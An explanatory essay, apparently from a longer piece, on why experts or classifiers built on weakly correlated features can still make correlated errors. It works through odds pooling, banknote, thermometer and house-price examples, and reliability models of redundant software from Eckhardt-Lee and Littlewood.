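# Why low correlation between features does not guarantee independent errors among experts

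## Experts, features, errors and why independence matters

An expert is any person, model or program that judges an input, such as a chest X-ray or an exam question. Combining experts means turning their judgements of the same input into one answer or probability. A group of experts can do better than its best member, but how much better depends on how their mistakes relate to each other. Experts can correct one another if they go wrong on different inputs, but if they go wrong on the same ones, adding a second or third expert increases confidence and does little to improve accuracy.

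Experts that use different, weakly correlated features (measured properties of the input) do not necessarily make independent errors. People who combine experts often assume they do. They can't count errors until they know the true answers, so they reason from how the experts work instead.

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, contains both the inference and the objection to it. One participant wanted to combine probabilities from several classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The asker explained in a later post, *A follow-up probability question*, that the task was to find the place on a bacterium's DNA where the copying of a gene begins. A gene typically has between 1 and 20 candidate sites. DanielLC and other participants had recommended multiplying odds, which the asker recognised as equivalent to adding up bits of information for and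 against each site. The method requires independent experts, and the asker assumed that the classifiers were independent, usually because they had learned from different features with low correlations.

Another participant replied that this does not make the addition correct, because the correlation that matters is between the experts. Experts with uncorrelated features can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others "in ways that affect all of the features". The participant advised checking how the experts' probabilities correlate. Someone who checked only the features would quite likely end up overconfident. The participant cited experience with the same problem at work but gave no data.

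### Multiplying odds

A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 75% is 3:1. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. In terms of odds, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim starts at a probability of 50%, or odds of 1:1. One expert investigates and reports 75%, or 3:1, so this expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second expert also starts from 1:1 and reports 75%. If the two experts have independent evidence, the combined odds are 1 × 3 × 3, or 9:1, which is 90%. If the second expert merely repeated the first one's report, the second 75% adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 75%.

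Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. The log odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.10 for 75% and 2.20 for 90%, and independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. The starting log odds must first be subtracted from each report, or the sum counts them more than once. A gene case in *A follow-up probability question* shows how. With four candidate sites, each site starts at odds of 1:3. A certain overlap with the neighbouring gene raised the probability to 90%, or 9:1, so the overlap has a likelihood ratio of 27. In a gene with only two candidates, where the odds start at 1:1, the same overlap should give 27:1, or 96%.

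Multiplying can give a result outside the range of the experts' own numbers, which people find hard to accept. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined that 40% of baseball players hit more than ten home runs in a season, and that two forecasters give a particular player a 70% and an 80% chance. The commenter would have settled on 75%. The asker replied that if the estimates are independent, the result must be above 80%, since the second forecaster adds a further reason to think this player is better than average. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 2:3 by the two likelihood ratios, 3.5 and 6, gives 14:1, or 93%. But the asker also assumed that classifiers, unlike human experts, are uncorrelated, and another commenter asked whether that was necessarily true, since the algorithms might share a systematic bias.

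Averaging probabilities of 70% and 80% can never produce 93%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2016) counts it as a shortcoming of averaging that the result is never more extreme than the most extreme input. AlexMennen's 2021 LessWrong post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends averaging for cases where one expert has already taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. The same post accepts multiplication where the evidence is independent. Two experts who each move from 50% down to 25% should then together bring the probability to 10%, and two who each move from 10% up to 25% should bring it to 50%. Each rule is therefore correct only under an assumption about how the experts relate, and usually nobody has checked that assumption.

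The error from wrongly assuming independence grows quickly with the number of experts. If ten independent experts each give 75%, multiplying their 3:1 odds from an even start gives 59,049:1, or 99.998%. If the ten are copies of one expert, the result should be 75%. Treating the copies as independent doesn't change the decision of someone who acts on anything above 50%, but someone who needs 95% will act when they shouldn't.

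### What has to be independent

Statisticians call the multiplication rule the independent opinion pool. As *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) explains, it assumes that the experts are conditionally independent given the true answer, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one expert's report gives no further information about another's. The paper also notes that the rule is a weighted sum of log odds in which every expert has weight one. Two experts at 75% combine to 90% with weights of one and to 75% with weights of one half, so choosing between those results means choosing the weights.

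An ordinary case helps with the definitions. Two cashiers check banknotes for forgeries. One rubs the paper, and the other holds the note up to the light and looks at the watermark. Each note is an input, the true answer is "genuine" or "forged", and the feel of the paper and the look of the watermark are the features. An error is a wrong verdict. (If the cashiers gave probabilities, the error would be the numerical miss: 0.3 for a cashier who gave 70% to a note that is in fact forged.)

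Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures the strength and direction of the straight-line relationship between two quantities. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because it means that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. Zero correlation guarantees independence for two yes/no facts, but not for measured quantities.

There are also two ways to compute the correlation between two features. The pooled correlation uses all inputs, while the within-class correlation uses only inputs with the same true answer, such as only genuine notes or only forged ones. Suppose half the notes are forged. The paper feels right on 90% of genuine notes and 10% of forged ones, the watermark looks right at the same rates, and the two features are independent within each class. Both features then seem right on 81% of genuine notes and 1% of forged ones,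 which is 41% of all notes. If they were independent across all notes, it would be 25%. The pooled correlation is 0.64, and the within-class correlation is zero. Multiplying the odds is exactly right here despite the high pooled correlation, because the rule only requires independence within each class.

A low pooled correlation is therefore little reassurance that errors are independent. The true answer pushes both features in the same direction, so two yes/no features that are each informative and conditionally independent must show some pooled correlation. If they show none, some dependence within the classes is cancelling the effect of the true answer. A report that features have low correlations means little unless we know whether the correlations were pooled or computed within each class.

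Now suppose that 2% of genuine notes go through a washing machine, which spoils both the paper and the watermark, while each feature is still wrong on 10% of genuine notes overall. The within-class correlation among genuine notes rises from zero to 0.18, which many people would call low. But the two features are now wrong together on 2.7% of genuine notes instead of 1%. When both cashiers reject a note, the chance that it is genuine rises from about 1 in 82 to about 1 in 32. The cashiers have not spoken to each other, and they use different senses to check different features. They still make errors together because washed notes are hard inputs, meaning inputs with a well above average chance of error.

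The comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* contain a neater example of separately gathered evidence that fails the test. Two people start by giving 50% to the claim that a ball drawn from an urn will be black. Each then takes a large sample independently and finds that about 25% of the balls are black. Multiplying their odds would give 10%, which is absurd, because the answer is still about 25%. The post's author replied that the two sources are not independent, since each person can expect the other to see the same proportion, even before either knows what it is. The samples are independent given the contents of the urn, but multiplication requires them to be independent given only the colour of the next ball, and they are not. Similarly, two experts' errors may be independent for any particular banknote but dependent over the whole pile, because some notes are hard for both.

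### What accuracy leaves open

When experts agree, the probability that they are right depends on how their errors overlap as well as on how often each is right. Suppose half of a set of banknotes are forged, and two cashiers each correctly identify 75% of the forged notes and 75% of the genuine ones. Given only one cashier's verdict of "forged", the note is 75% likely to be forged. If both cashiers give that verdict, the probability depends on how often they misjudge the same notes.

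| How the errors relate | Both say "forged", per 100 forged notes | Both say "forged", per 100 genuine notes | Probability that the note is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent within each class | 56.25 | 6.25 | 90% |
| The second cashier copies the first | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Never wrong on the same note | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Never miss the same forgery, but always reject the same genuine notes | 50 | 25 | 67% |

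In the last row, agreement between two cashiers is weaker evidence than the judgment of one cashier alone. That case is contrived, but it is consistent with the accuracy figures. MathPages, a mathematics website, makes the same point with a puzzle about two predictors, Smith and Jones. The correct probability can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which assumptions one adds to the puzzle's stated conditions. Solving the puzzle requires the probabilities of all eight combinations of Smith's prediction, Jones's prediction and the outcome.

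According to MathPages, the two predictors' successes are unlikely to be uncorrelated, because Smith and Jones probably use some of the same criteria. Most people think of dependence in this way, as overlap in what the experts know. *Combining expert probabilities using the product of odds* (Frederic, Di Bacco and Lad, 2012) includes this overlap in its framework, where some units of information belong to only one party and others to both. If half of each expert's evidence, measured in log odds, is common to both, two experts at 75% should combine to about 84%, which is between the two answers above.

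The experts judging the washed banknotes share no information except that they are judging the same note, but for some notes that is enough to make their errors dependent. If shared information were the only source of dependence, low correlation between features would be fairly good evidence of independent errors, since experts with different features would have little information in common.

### Agreement, joint failure and shared wrong answers

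"Correlated experts" can mean that the experts give the same answers, that they are wrong on the same inputs, or that they give the same wrong answers. People confuse these meanings, and the measured correlation can differ a lot depending on which one is used. Suppose two programs each predict the start sites of 100 genes, with five candidate sites per gene, and each program picks the wrong site for 20 genes.

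Suppose two programs each pick a site for each of 100 genes, and each program is wrong on 20. If they err on entirely different genes, they agree on 60 genes and are never both wrong. If they err on the same 20 genes but pick different wrong sites, they agree on 80, and a biologist who re-examines every disagreement will find every error. If they also pick the same wrong sites, they agree on all 100, and the biologist has no disagreements to re-examine.

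Raw agreement is a poor guide to whether experts' errors are independent, because accurate experts agree on most inputs anyway. Two cashiers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, give the same verdict on 82% of notes, and on nearly all of those they are both right. The joint failure rate, which is the share of inputs on which both experts are wrong, is more informative. For the two programs, each wrong on 20% of genes, it is 20% if they err on the same genes and 4% if their errors are independent. The error correlation puts this comparison on a fixed scale. It is the correlation between two yes/no variables, whether the first expert was wrong and whether the second was. For the two programs, it is 1 when they err on the same genes, 0 when their errors are independent, and −0.25 when they never err on the same gene.

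None of these figures measures whether experts who are wrong give the same wrong answer. This isn't an issue for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. When there are five candidate sites or the answers are free-form, it has to be measured separately, and it matters most to anyone who treats a majority vote as a safeguard.

### The claim

The objector on LessWrong made a logical claim and an empirical one. The logical claim is that low correlation between features does not ensure that adding the evidence is correct, and a single counterexample is enough to establish it. The empirical claim is that experts with different features often make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for all of them. Establishing this requires checking experts' answers against the truth on each input, which arithmetic about banknotes cannot replace. The size of the effect matters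 as much as its existence, because error correlations of 0.05 and 0.6 call for quite different ways of combining the same experts.

The objector also claimed that correlated features "will of course mean correlated experts". This implication can fail too, because features can be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the experts' errors. Nobody in the exchange seems to have disputed the claim.

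## What feature correlation does and does not determine

In the washed-banknote example, washing spoiled both features in the same direction. This raised the within-class correlation from zero to 0.18, so computing correlations separately for genuine and forged notes might have revealed the problem. But that check isn't enough in general, because errors can be dependent even when the within-class correlation is exactly zero. The examples below are calculations on invented set-ups, with citations where a published work contains the same result.

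### Features that are unreliable on the same inputs

Suppose one cashier now uses an instrument that measures the thickness of the paper, and the other uses one that measures the density of the ink. Half the notes are genuine (Y = +1) and half are forged (Y = −1). Each instrument shows Y plus its own normally distributed noise, and each cashier says "genuine" when the reading is above zero. For both instruments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 80% of notes that are crisp and 4 on the 20% that are worn. Wear makes both readings less reliable, but it doesn't push them in the same direction.

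On a crisp note, a cashier errs only if the noise is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.275% of the time. On a worn note, a quarter of a standard deviation is enough, which happens 40.13% of the time. Each cashier's overall error rate is therefore 0.8 × 2.275% + 0.2 × 40.13%, or 9.8%.

Among notes with the same wear, the two cashiers' errors are independent. Both err on 0.05% of crisp notes and 16.1% of worn ones. Over the whole pile, both err on 3.3% of notes, compared with 1.0% if their errors were independent across the pile. The correlation between their errors is 0.26, and about 99% of the notes they both get wrong are worn. When the cashiers agree, they are wrong 3.8% of the time, rather than the 1.2% expected under independence.

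The feature correlations do not reveal this. Within each class the correlation is exactly 0, because the product of the two noises averages to zero at either level of wear. Over all notes the covariance of the readings is 1, all of it due to Y. The variance of each reading is 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.4, so the pooled correlation is 1/4.4, or about 0.23.

The sizes of the two noises are related even though the noises have no linear relationship, because a large noise in one reading suggests a worn note and hence a large noise in the other. The squares of the noises correlate at 0.28, so squaring the within-class deviations before correlating them would reveal the dependence. The cashiers' verdicts correlate at 0.74, far above the 0.23 for the readings they are based on. Worn notes supply most of the variance in the readings, but a verdict counts the same whether the reading was 0.1 or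 10.

Two uncorrelated yes/no features are always independent, but three or more can be dependent even when every pair is uncorrelated. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) gives an example with n agents in which every pair of signals is independent given the truth, yet agents who see all the signals can still choose wrongly with probability proportional to 1/n.

Checking experts two at a time cannot establish that all their errors are independent, as an example with 100 experts shows. Exactly 75 experts, chosen at random, are right on most inputs, but on the remaining 0.76% exactly 75 are wrong. Fixing the number at 75 makes any two experts' errors very slightly negatively correlated, and the rare reversals cancel this, so every pair is independent. The majority is still wrong on about one input in 130. With 100 fully independent experts of the same accuracy, it would be wrong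 on less than one in a million.

### What adding log odds requires

Bayes' rule, as *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* applies it to a set of reports, needs the probability of all the reports together under each possible truth. For two reports r₁ and r₂ about a banknote, this means multiplying the prior odds by

P(r₁ and r₂ | genuine) / P(r₁ and r₂ | forged).

Adding log odds replaces the joint likelihood ratio of two reports with the product of each report's own likelihood ratio. The two are equal if the reports are independent within each class. They are also equal if dependence multiplies the numerator and denominator of the joint ratio by the same factor, because the factor cancels.

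The cancelling case matters for hard inputs. Suppose the cashiers can see whether a note is worn, and they report 97.7% confidence on crisp notes and 59.9% on worn ones. When two cashiers agree on a worn note, multiplying their odds gives 2.2:1, or 69%, which is how often two agreeing cashiers are right about worn notes. Their errors are still correlated at 0.26. The earlier calculation failed because the cashiers reported the same 90% confidence on every note. Multiplying those odds gives about 84:1, when the correct figure is 26:1. Multiplying odds therefore still works with correlated errors if each expert detects how hard the input is and lowers its confidence accordingly. This condition is demanding, and low feature correlation does nothing to ensure it.

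Adding the two reports' log odds can also be wrong when the pooled correlation is zero. If the instruments' readings had the same variances as before but no pooled correlation, the noises would need a correlation of −0.29 within each class to cancel the effect of the true answer. With normally distributed noise of the same size on every note, the correct log odds would then be 1.42 times the sum of the two reports' log odds, so adding them would understate the evidence. When the pooled correlation is low, adding can therefore either overstate or understate the evidence.

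### Numerical predictions from independent features

Errors can be dependent even without a hidden noise level. Suppose two valuers predict house prices, one from floor area and the other from the age of the building, and these two features are independent. Let Y be the price and X₁ and X₂ the two features, each measured from its average and scaled to have variance 1.

The best straight-line prediction from floor area is r₁X₁, where r₁ is the correlation between floor area and price. The share of the variance in price that it explains is R₁² = r₁². The other valuer predicts r₂X₂, and the errors are e₁ = Y − r₁X₁ and e₂ = Y − r₂X₂. Their variances are 1 − R₁² and 1 − R₂². Multiplying out their product and taking the average (written E) gives the covariance:

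E[e₁e₂] = E[Y²] − r₁E[X₁Y] − r₂E[X₂Y] + r₁r₂E[X₁X₂] = 1 − R₁² − R₂² + 0.

The last term vanishes because the features are uncorrelated. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

error correlation = (1 − R₁² − R₂²) / √((1 − R₁²)(1 − R₂²)).

This is never negative, because uncorrelated features explain separate portions of the variance, which can't add up to more than the whole. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) proves that, for probabilities too, the reductions in variance from independent signals cannot add up to more than the original variance.

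If each valuer's feature explains 30% of the variance in price, the correlation between their errors is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. If each explains only 10%, the correlation is 0.89. It is zero only when the two features together fully determine the price. Both valuers miss anything that neither feature captures, such as the state of the roof, and this shared part of their errors grows as the features explain less of the price.

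The second valuer still adds useful information. A single valuer leaves 70% of the variance in price unexplained. Averaging the two predictions reduces this to 55%, and adding both valuers' departures from the average price to that average reduces it to 40%, the lowest possible with these features. Addition is the best rule here even though the errors are strongly correlated, because the independent features contribute separate parts of the price, so an error correlation alone doesn't determine which combining rule to use.

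The correlation between experts' errors also depends on what counts as an error. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (Tumer and Ghosh, 1999) defines a classifier's error as the gap between its output and the true probability of the class given the input. It shows that if these gaps are uncorrelated, averaging N unbiased classifiers divides the added error rate by N, to a first approximation. The added error rate is the part above the Bayes error, the lowest error rate achievable from the input. Suppose the Bayes error is 5% and each classifier adds another 5%. Averaging five classifiers would then reduce the total from 10% to 6%. Most of the remaining mistakes are common to all five, even though their errors, as the paper defines them, are uncorrelated.

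### Forecasters who hold different information

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) use the same idea to model forecasters in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*. An event happens if the sum of a large pool of information, with total variance 1, is above zero. One forecaster sees a share δ₁ of the pool and another sees δ₂, with an overlap of ρ. The part that neither sees has variance 1 + ρ − δ₁ − δ₂ and contributes to both forecasters' errors about the sum. With no overlap, the error correlation is the same as for the two valuers. If each forecaster sees 30% of the pool, the error correlation is 0.57 with no overlap and 0.71 when a third of what each sees is common to both.

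Two reports of 75% also combine differently in this model. If the forecasters each see 30% of the pool and share nothing, the combined probability is 96%, higher than the 90% from multiplying odds. This is because each forecaster knows a part of the sum that the other doesn't, so combining their reports also leaves less of it unknown. If half of what each forecaster knows is common to both, the combined probability is 83%.

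Overlap becomes unavoidable as the group grows. If ten forecasters each see 30% of the pool, an average of three see each piece.

Satopää and colleagues contrast the partial-information model with a measurement-error model, in which every forecaster estimates the same "true" probability with private noise. Averaging suits the measurement-error model. They argue that the partial-information model better describes real forecasters, because moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 1 tends to improve it. I put less weight on this evidence than they do, because forecasts that are independent given the outcome should also be combined into a forecast more extreme than their average.

 

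This evidence therefore counts against noise around a "true" probability, but it doesn't show that forecasters hold separate pieces of information. The model also assumes that forecasters are well calibrated, meaning events they call 75% likely happen 75% of the time. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic.

### Answers that are fully independent

Full independence, unlike low correlation, does keep joint failures rare in one important case. Take two experts who answer yes or no, with error rates q₁ and q₂. Suppose their answers are independent over all inputs and one of them says yes half the time. They then agree on exactly half of the inputs, whatever the other expert's habits. On a yes/no question, exactly one expert is wrong whenever the two disagree. If J is the joint failure rate, exactly one is wrong on q₁ + q₂ − 2J of inputs. Setting this equal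 to one half gives

J = (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 1/4.

If errors were independent, both experts would fail with probability q₁q₂, which is larger than J by (½ − q₁)(½ − q₂). This difference is positive if both experts beat chance. Two experts who each err 30% of the time would both fail on 5% of inputs, compared with 9% under independent errors. *Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) established the general result that independent predictions are negatively correlated in their correctness when experts form them by interpreting parts of the input. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) states that, in the yes/no case, this holds when the predictions beat chance and give the two answers equally often.

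But good experts can't satisfy the assumption. J can't be negative, so the two error rates must average at least 25%. He and colleagues give the same limit for symmetric yes/no signals, where two equally accurate, independent experts can each be right at most 75% of the time. The limit is lower for larger groups. Their bound on variance implies that ten equally accurate, mutually independent experts can each be right at most about 66% of the time when yes and no are equally common.

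If two experts each err on 10% of inputs and each say yes half the time, the correlation between their answers must be at least 0.6. So a low correlation between the features of two accurate experts can't mean that their answers are nearly independent. The worn notes are an example where the feature correlation and the answer correlation differ widely.

An example from He and colleagues reaches the 75% limit. Three people each see one of three fair coin tosses and must say which side most of the coins show. The tosses are independent, and each person is right 75% of the time if they answer with the side they see. No two people are ever wrong together, and the error correlation for any pair is −0.33.

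If the same two people report probabilities of 75% and 25% instead of voting, their errors are positively correlated rather than negatively correlated. With heads counted as 1, tails as 0, and each error measured as the truth minus the report, the correlation is +0.67, because both reports are too low when the majority is heads and too high when it is tails. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on whether someone is counting their votes or averaging their forecasts.

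Multiplying odds is also wrong here because it gives an underconfident estimate. When two people both report 75% for heads, the majority is certainly heads, but multiplying their odds gives only 90%. Their signals are independent over all inputs but dependent once the majority is known.

The reassuring result also depends heavily on the balance between yes and no answers. Suppose 1,110 notes in a pile of 10,000 are forged, and each cashier flags 500 notes. Both flag the same 25, as independence requires, and all 25 are forged. Each flags another 475 alone, of which 380 are forged. Neither flags the remaining 325 forgeries. Each cashier is wrong on 800 notes, fewer than the 1,110 errors from calling every note genuine. Both are wrong on 325 notes, whereas independent errors would give 64. The error correlation is 0.35 even though the verdicts are independent. Problems where most inputs are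 negative and each expert catches a minority of the positives are common enough that nobody should rely on the balanced case without checking that it applies.

Even where the balanced result applies, its benefit can be tiny. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, say that people who consider non-overlapping attributes of a situation will make negatively correlated predictions, and use overlap in attributes as a proxy for diversity. If the attributes are independent, the predictions are independent too, and only their correctness is negatively correlated. When the outcome is the majority of 101 equally important attributes and each person looks at a different one, that correlation is only −0.006.

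### Correlated features with unrelated errors

Two thermometers in the same garden can have correlated readings but independent errors. They are a counterexample to the LessWrong objector's assumption that correlated features mean correlated experts, if "correlated experts" means experts with correlated errors. If the temperature has variance 1 and each thermometer adds independent noise with variance 0.25, the readings have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1.25, so they correlate at 0.8. They correlate because both follow the temperature. The errors are the two noises, which correlate at 0. Averaging the readings therefore halves the error variance to 0.125.

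Two forecasters who report the raw readings of separate thermometers can have independent errors. But a forecaster who wants the smallest squared error from one thermometer would shrink its reading towards the average temperature, multiplying its departure from that average by 0.8. This lowers the error variance from 0.25 to 0.20, but the errors of two such forecasters correlate at 0.2, because both tend to underestimate on hot days and overestimate on cold ones.

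Thermometers give what Hong and Page call generated signals, which are noisy readings of the quantity itself. Hong and Page consider conditional independence a reasonable starting assumption for such signals. Classifiers that use different features of an input are closer to what they call interpreted signals, where each expert sees some attributes and predicts the outcome from them. Wellman and colleagues report that, for interpreted yes/no signals, conditional independence holds for essentially one outcome function, and only if each expert sees every attribute except one, with a different attribute missing for each. They call this "a very unrealistic case". The result assumes that the attributes fully determine the outcome, and it concerns only exact independence, not the size of any dependence. Still, using different features is a poor reason to expect the independence that adding log odds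 requires.

Errors can be nearly independent or clearly dependent whether feature correlation is low or high. In the table, each weak instrument has its own noise with a standard deviation of 2 on every note. The thermometers on a sunny wall share a noise of variance 0.2, and each also has its own noise of variance 0.05.

| Features | Errors | Example | Pooled feature correlation | Error correlation | Effect of a second expert |
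|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly correlated | Independent | Two weak instruments with separate noise | 0.20 | 0 | Error rate falls from 31% to 17% when the verdicts agree |
| Weakly correlated | Dependent | Two instruments that are both unreliable on worn notes | 0.23 | 0.26 | Error rate falls from 9.8% to 3.8% when the verdicts agree, not to 1.2% |
| Strongly correlated | Uncorrelated | Two thermometers with separate noise | 0.80 | 0 | Averaging cuts the error variance from 0.25 to 0.125 |
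| Strongly correlated | Dependent | Two thermometers on the same sunny wall | 0.96 | 0.80 | Averaging cuts the error variance from 0.25 to only 0.225 |

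## Models in which some inputs are harder than others

The worn banknotes are a special case of a result that reliability engineers reached in the 1980s. Engineers who need a very dependable program sometimes have several teams write it separately, run every version on each input and take a majority vote. In a reactor's shutdown system, either of two versions can stop the plant, so the system fails only if both versions fail. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Many engineers assumed the failures were independent because the teams never spoke to each other.

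### Two programs from one population

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the population of all programs that programmers might write for a given job. They treat commissioning a program as drawing one at random from this population, and commissioning another from a team that has no contact with the first as a second, independent draw. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of the population that fails on x. A finished program either always fails on x or never does, so the randomness comes from not knowing beforehand which program a team will write.

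On a fixed input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The programs are drawn independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Once the input is known, the first program's failure does not change the probability that the second fails.

In use, nobody knows which input will come next. Let E stand for the average over inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. One program fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

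P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. Since a variance is never negative, the true probability that both fail is never lower than this product. The two are equal only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Dividing the variance by E[θ](1 − E[θ]) gives the error correlation, which is 0.04 for the coins.

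Failures can be dependent even when every input is easy for most programs. In one hypothetical population from Eckhardt and Lee, no more than a tenth of the programs fail on any one input, and on about 99% of inputs, none fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The error correlation is only 0.03, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When errors are this rare, even a small correlation greatly increases the joint failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that a majority vote needs seventeen versions from this population to fail less than once in a billion inputs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

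### Five inputs and four programs

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has five possible inputs and four programs that a team might write, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Input | Share of use | Programs that fail | Difficulty θ | Share of a single program's failures |
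|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 99% | None | 0 | 0% |
| x₂ | 0.1% | A | 0.1 | 2% |
| x₃ | 0.4% | B, C | 0.6 | 41% |
| x₄ | 0.45% | A, B, C | 0.7 | 54% |
| x₅ | 0.05% | D | 0.3 | 3% |

A randomly drawn program fails at a rate of 0.0058, and two drawn independently fail together at a rate of 0.0037. If their failures were independent, the joint rate would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.0000336, which is too low by a factor of 110. Adding the second program prevents a little over a third of failures, compared with more than 99% under independence. About half of the joint failures occur because both teams wrote the same program, which is likely only because there are so few to choose from. If the teams never wrote the same program, the joint rate would be 0.0027, still about 80 times the rate under independence.

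One program's failure is evidence that the input is a hard one. Before either program runs, the chance that the next input is x₃ or x₄ is under 1%. Once one program has failed, that chance rises to 96%, because these two inputs cause nearly all failures. The other program's chance of failing therefore rises from 0.58% to 64%. In general, it rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

R. P. Hughes published much the same model for hardware in 1987, apparently independently. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains it with a cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one. Some operating environments are more stressful than others for that type of pump, and Hughes counts even maintenance policy as part of the environment. If one pump fails to start, the environment is probably stressful, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. If each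 pump fails 10% of the time and all environments are equally stressful, both fail together 1% of the time. But if both pumps always fail in the same tenth of environments and never in the rest, they fail together 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection.

### Experts from different populations

Experts who use different features may find different inputs hard, which a single θ(x) cannot represent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each team draw from its own population. Their case is a project that makes teams use different methods, such as different programming languages, in the hope that inputs which are hard with one method will be easy with another. Methods A and B now have separate difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x). Both programs fail on a fixed input with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over inputs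 gives

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. For example, if half of all inputs are long and half are short, programs from method A might have a 10% chance of failing on a long input and a 2% chance on a short one, with the figures reversed for method B. Every program fails on 6% of inputs on average. Two programs from the same method both fail on 0.52% of inputs, while a program from A and one from B both fail on 0.20%. The figure would be 0.36% if failures were independent, so the mixed pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

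Littlewood and Miller found that the two difficulties were positively correlated in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers. They found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived in their review and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

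The covariance can be negative, as it is in the three-coin example from the previous section. Two people who look at different coins make errors that correlate at −0.33. Eckhardt and Lee's formula never gives a negative figure because it assumes that each person picks a coin at random. Two people who do so pick the same coin a third of the time, and then whenever one is wrong, so is the other. The correlation over all such draws is +0.11. Deliberately giving experts different features can therefore work better than letting each choose at random.

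Using different methods isn't always an improvement, though. If method B is much worse than method A, a program from each can fail together more often than two from A. Even when the methods are equally accurate, mixing them can make a majority vote worse. Suppose freezing, fog and high wind each account for 1% of inputs, and no two occur together. Every program from method A fails in freezing and fog, every one from B in fog and wind, and every one from C in freezing and wind. Each program is wrong on 2% of inputs, and so is a majority of three programs from method A. But if one program comes from each method, two of the three are wrong in each kind of weather, so the majority is wrong on 3% of inputs. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix when two of three programs must be right.

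### One channel reads pressure and the other temperature

*A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) considers the case closest to the claim about features. Two channels of a protection system decide separately whether to shut down a plant, one using pressure, p, and the other temperature, t. Engineers call this functional diversity, and some had argued that it would make the channels' failures independent.

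An input is now a pair of readings. The pressure program has difficulty θ₁(p) and the temperature program has difficulty θ₂(t). Littlewood and colleagues grant a strong assumption, that the two programs fail independently for every fixed pair of readings. The joint failure rate is then

E[θ₁(p)θ₂(t)] = E[θ₁(p)]E[θ₂(t)] + Cov(θ₁(p), θ₂(t)).

The covariance is zero if pressure and temperature are independent, but the researchers think this will never be true of the situations a protection system faces. It is also zero if the difficulties happen to be uncorrelated, but they see a strong possibility that the correlation is positive. They still recommend functional diversity as good practice, but they object to treating it as proof of independence.

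A low correlation between pressure and temperature does not guarantee that the programs fail independently, because that depends on the covariance between the difficulties of the readings. For example, both readings in a plant might be far from normal in 10% of emergencies and close to normal in the rest. If each reading is equally likely to be above or below normal, whatever the other reading is, their correlation is exactly zero. If each program fails on 0.1% of near-normal readings and 5% of extreme ones, it fails in 0.59% of emergencies. Both fail in 0.025%, about seven times the rate under independence.

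Strongly correlated readings can also be harmless. If pressure and temperature rise together, but the pressure program is unreliable only at the bottom of its range and the temperature program only at the top, the two programs rarely fail together.

Writing the difficulty as θ₁(p) assumes that the pressure program's chance of failing depends only on the pressure. This is reasonable if a specification, such as "shut down above this value", fixes the correct output for every pressure. It is much less reasonable for experts who judge a fact that depends on both features. The difficulty is then θ₁(p, t), so independent features no longer guarantee independent errors, as with the two house valuers.

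In a hypothetical plant, pressure and temperature are independent, and each is low 60% of the time, raised 30% of the time and high 10% of the time. The plant must shut down if either reading is high or if both are raised. A program that receives only the pressure reading makes the fewest errors by shutting the plant down only when pressure is high, because a raised pressure calls for a shutdown just 40% of the time. It is wrong on 18% of inputs, and so is the best program that receives only temperature. Both are wrong when both readings are raised, which happens 9% of the time, compared with 3.2% if their errors were independent. The error correlation is 0.39. Better programming can't remove these failures, because each program lacks the other reading.

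The assumption of independence on each fixed input can also fail. For example, managers could send both teams the same mistaken correction to the specification. Littlewood and colleagues warn in their note that it is then difficult to reason about the degree of dependence, and that doing so would probably require understanding how the faults arose.

### Hard inputs and misleading inputs

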